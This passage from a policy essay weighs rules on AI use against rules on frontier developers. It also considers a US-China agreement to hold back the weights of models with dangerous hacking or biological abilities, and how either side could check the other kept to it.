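Ball and Ramakrishnan give the main argument against relying on rules about how AI is used in their paper on entity-based regulation. Such rules can cost as much as rules on models, and often more, because they burden every business that adopts AI. Higher costs for users also reduce demand, which hurts developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the EU's AI Act and the state bills it inspired as examples. Rules on use may therefore be no cheaper for people who oppose frontier-firm rules because of their cost.

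Rules on use are also least effective against the people most likely to cause a catastrophe. Fraud and computer crime are already illegal, and terrorists would ignore a requirement to file impact assessments. Such rules are much more promising for preventing accidents at companies that want to obey the law, provided the companies know which models they are using. The House committees found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, so their proposed bill of materials is useful even to someone who opposes the ban.

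### Agreements with China

If China adopted similar rules, attackers would have fewer capable developers to turn to. This would probably require an agreement between governments, because a promise from one company would leave too many others unrestricted. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models.

China has reasons both to agree and to refuse. Criminals can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and an engineered pathogen would spread across borders. But according to the House committees, China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and publishing good models helps to build one. Interconnects noted that Xi Jinping committed himself to open models the same week Moonshot launched K3. However, the committees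 also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping more of their best models private.

Anthropic argues that America would have the best chance of a safety agreement if it had a large lead. A lead would give America more to offer and more to withhold. But a country that is far behind may suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it behind, and it has less reason to fear its own models. An agreement might be easier to reach if the two countries were nearly equal, since each could offer the other the same restraint and would face similar dangers without it.

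The usual objection is that neither government could check whether the other was keeping its word. This is a serious problem for a limit on training, which can happen in secret. It is less serious for an agreement to delay publishing the weights of models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities, because anyone can see when weights are published. If both countries held such weights back for six months, defenders would get more time without either country slowing its research. Each government would still have to trust the other's tests of which models were dangerous, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't using the unpublished models for its own attacks.
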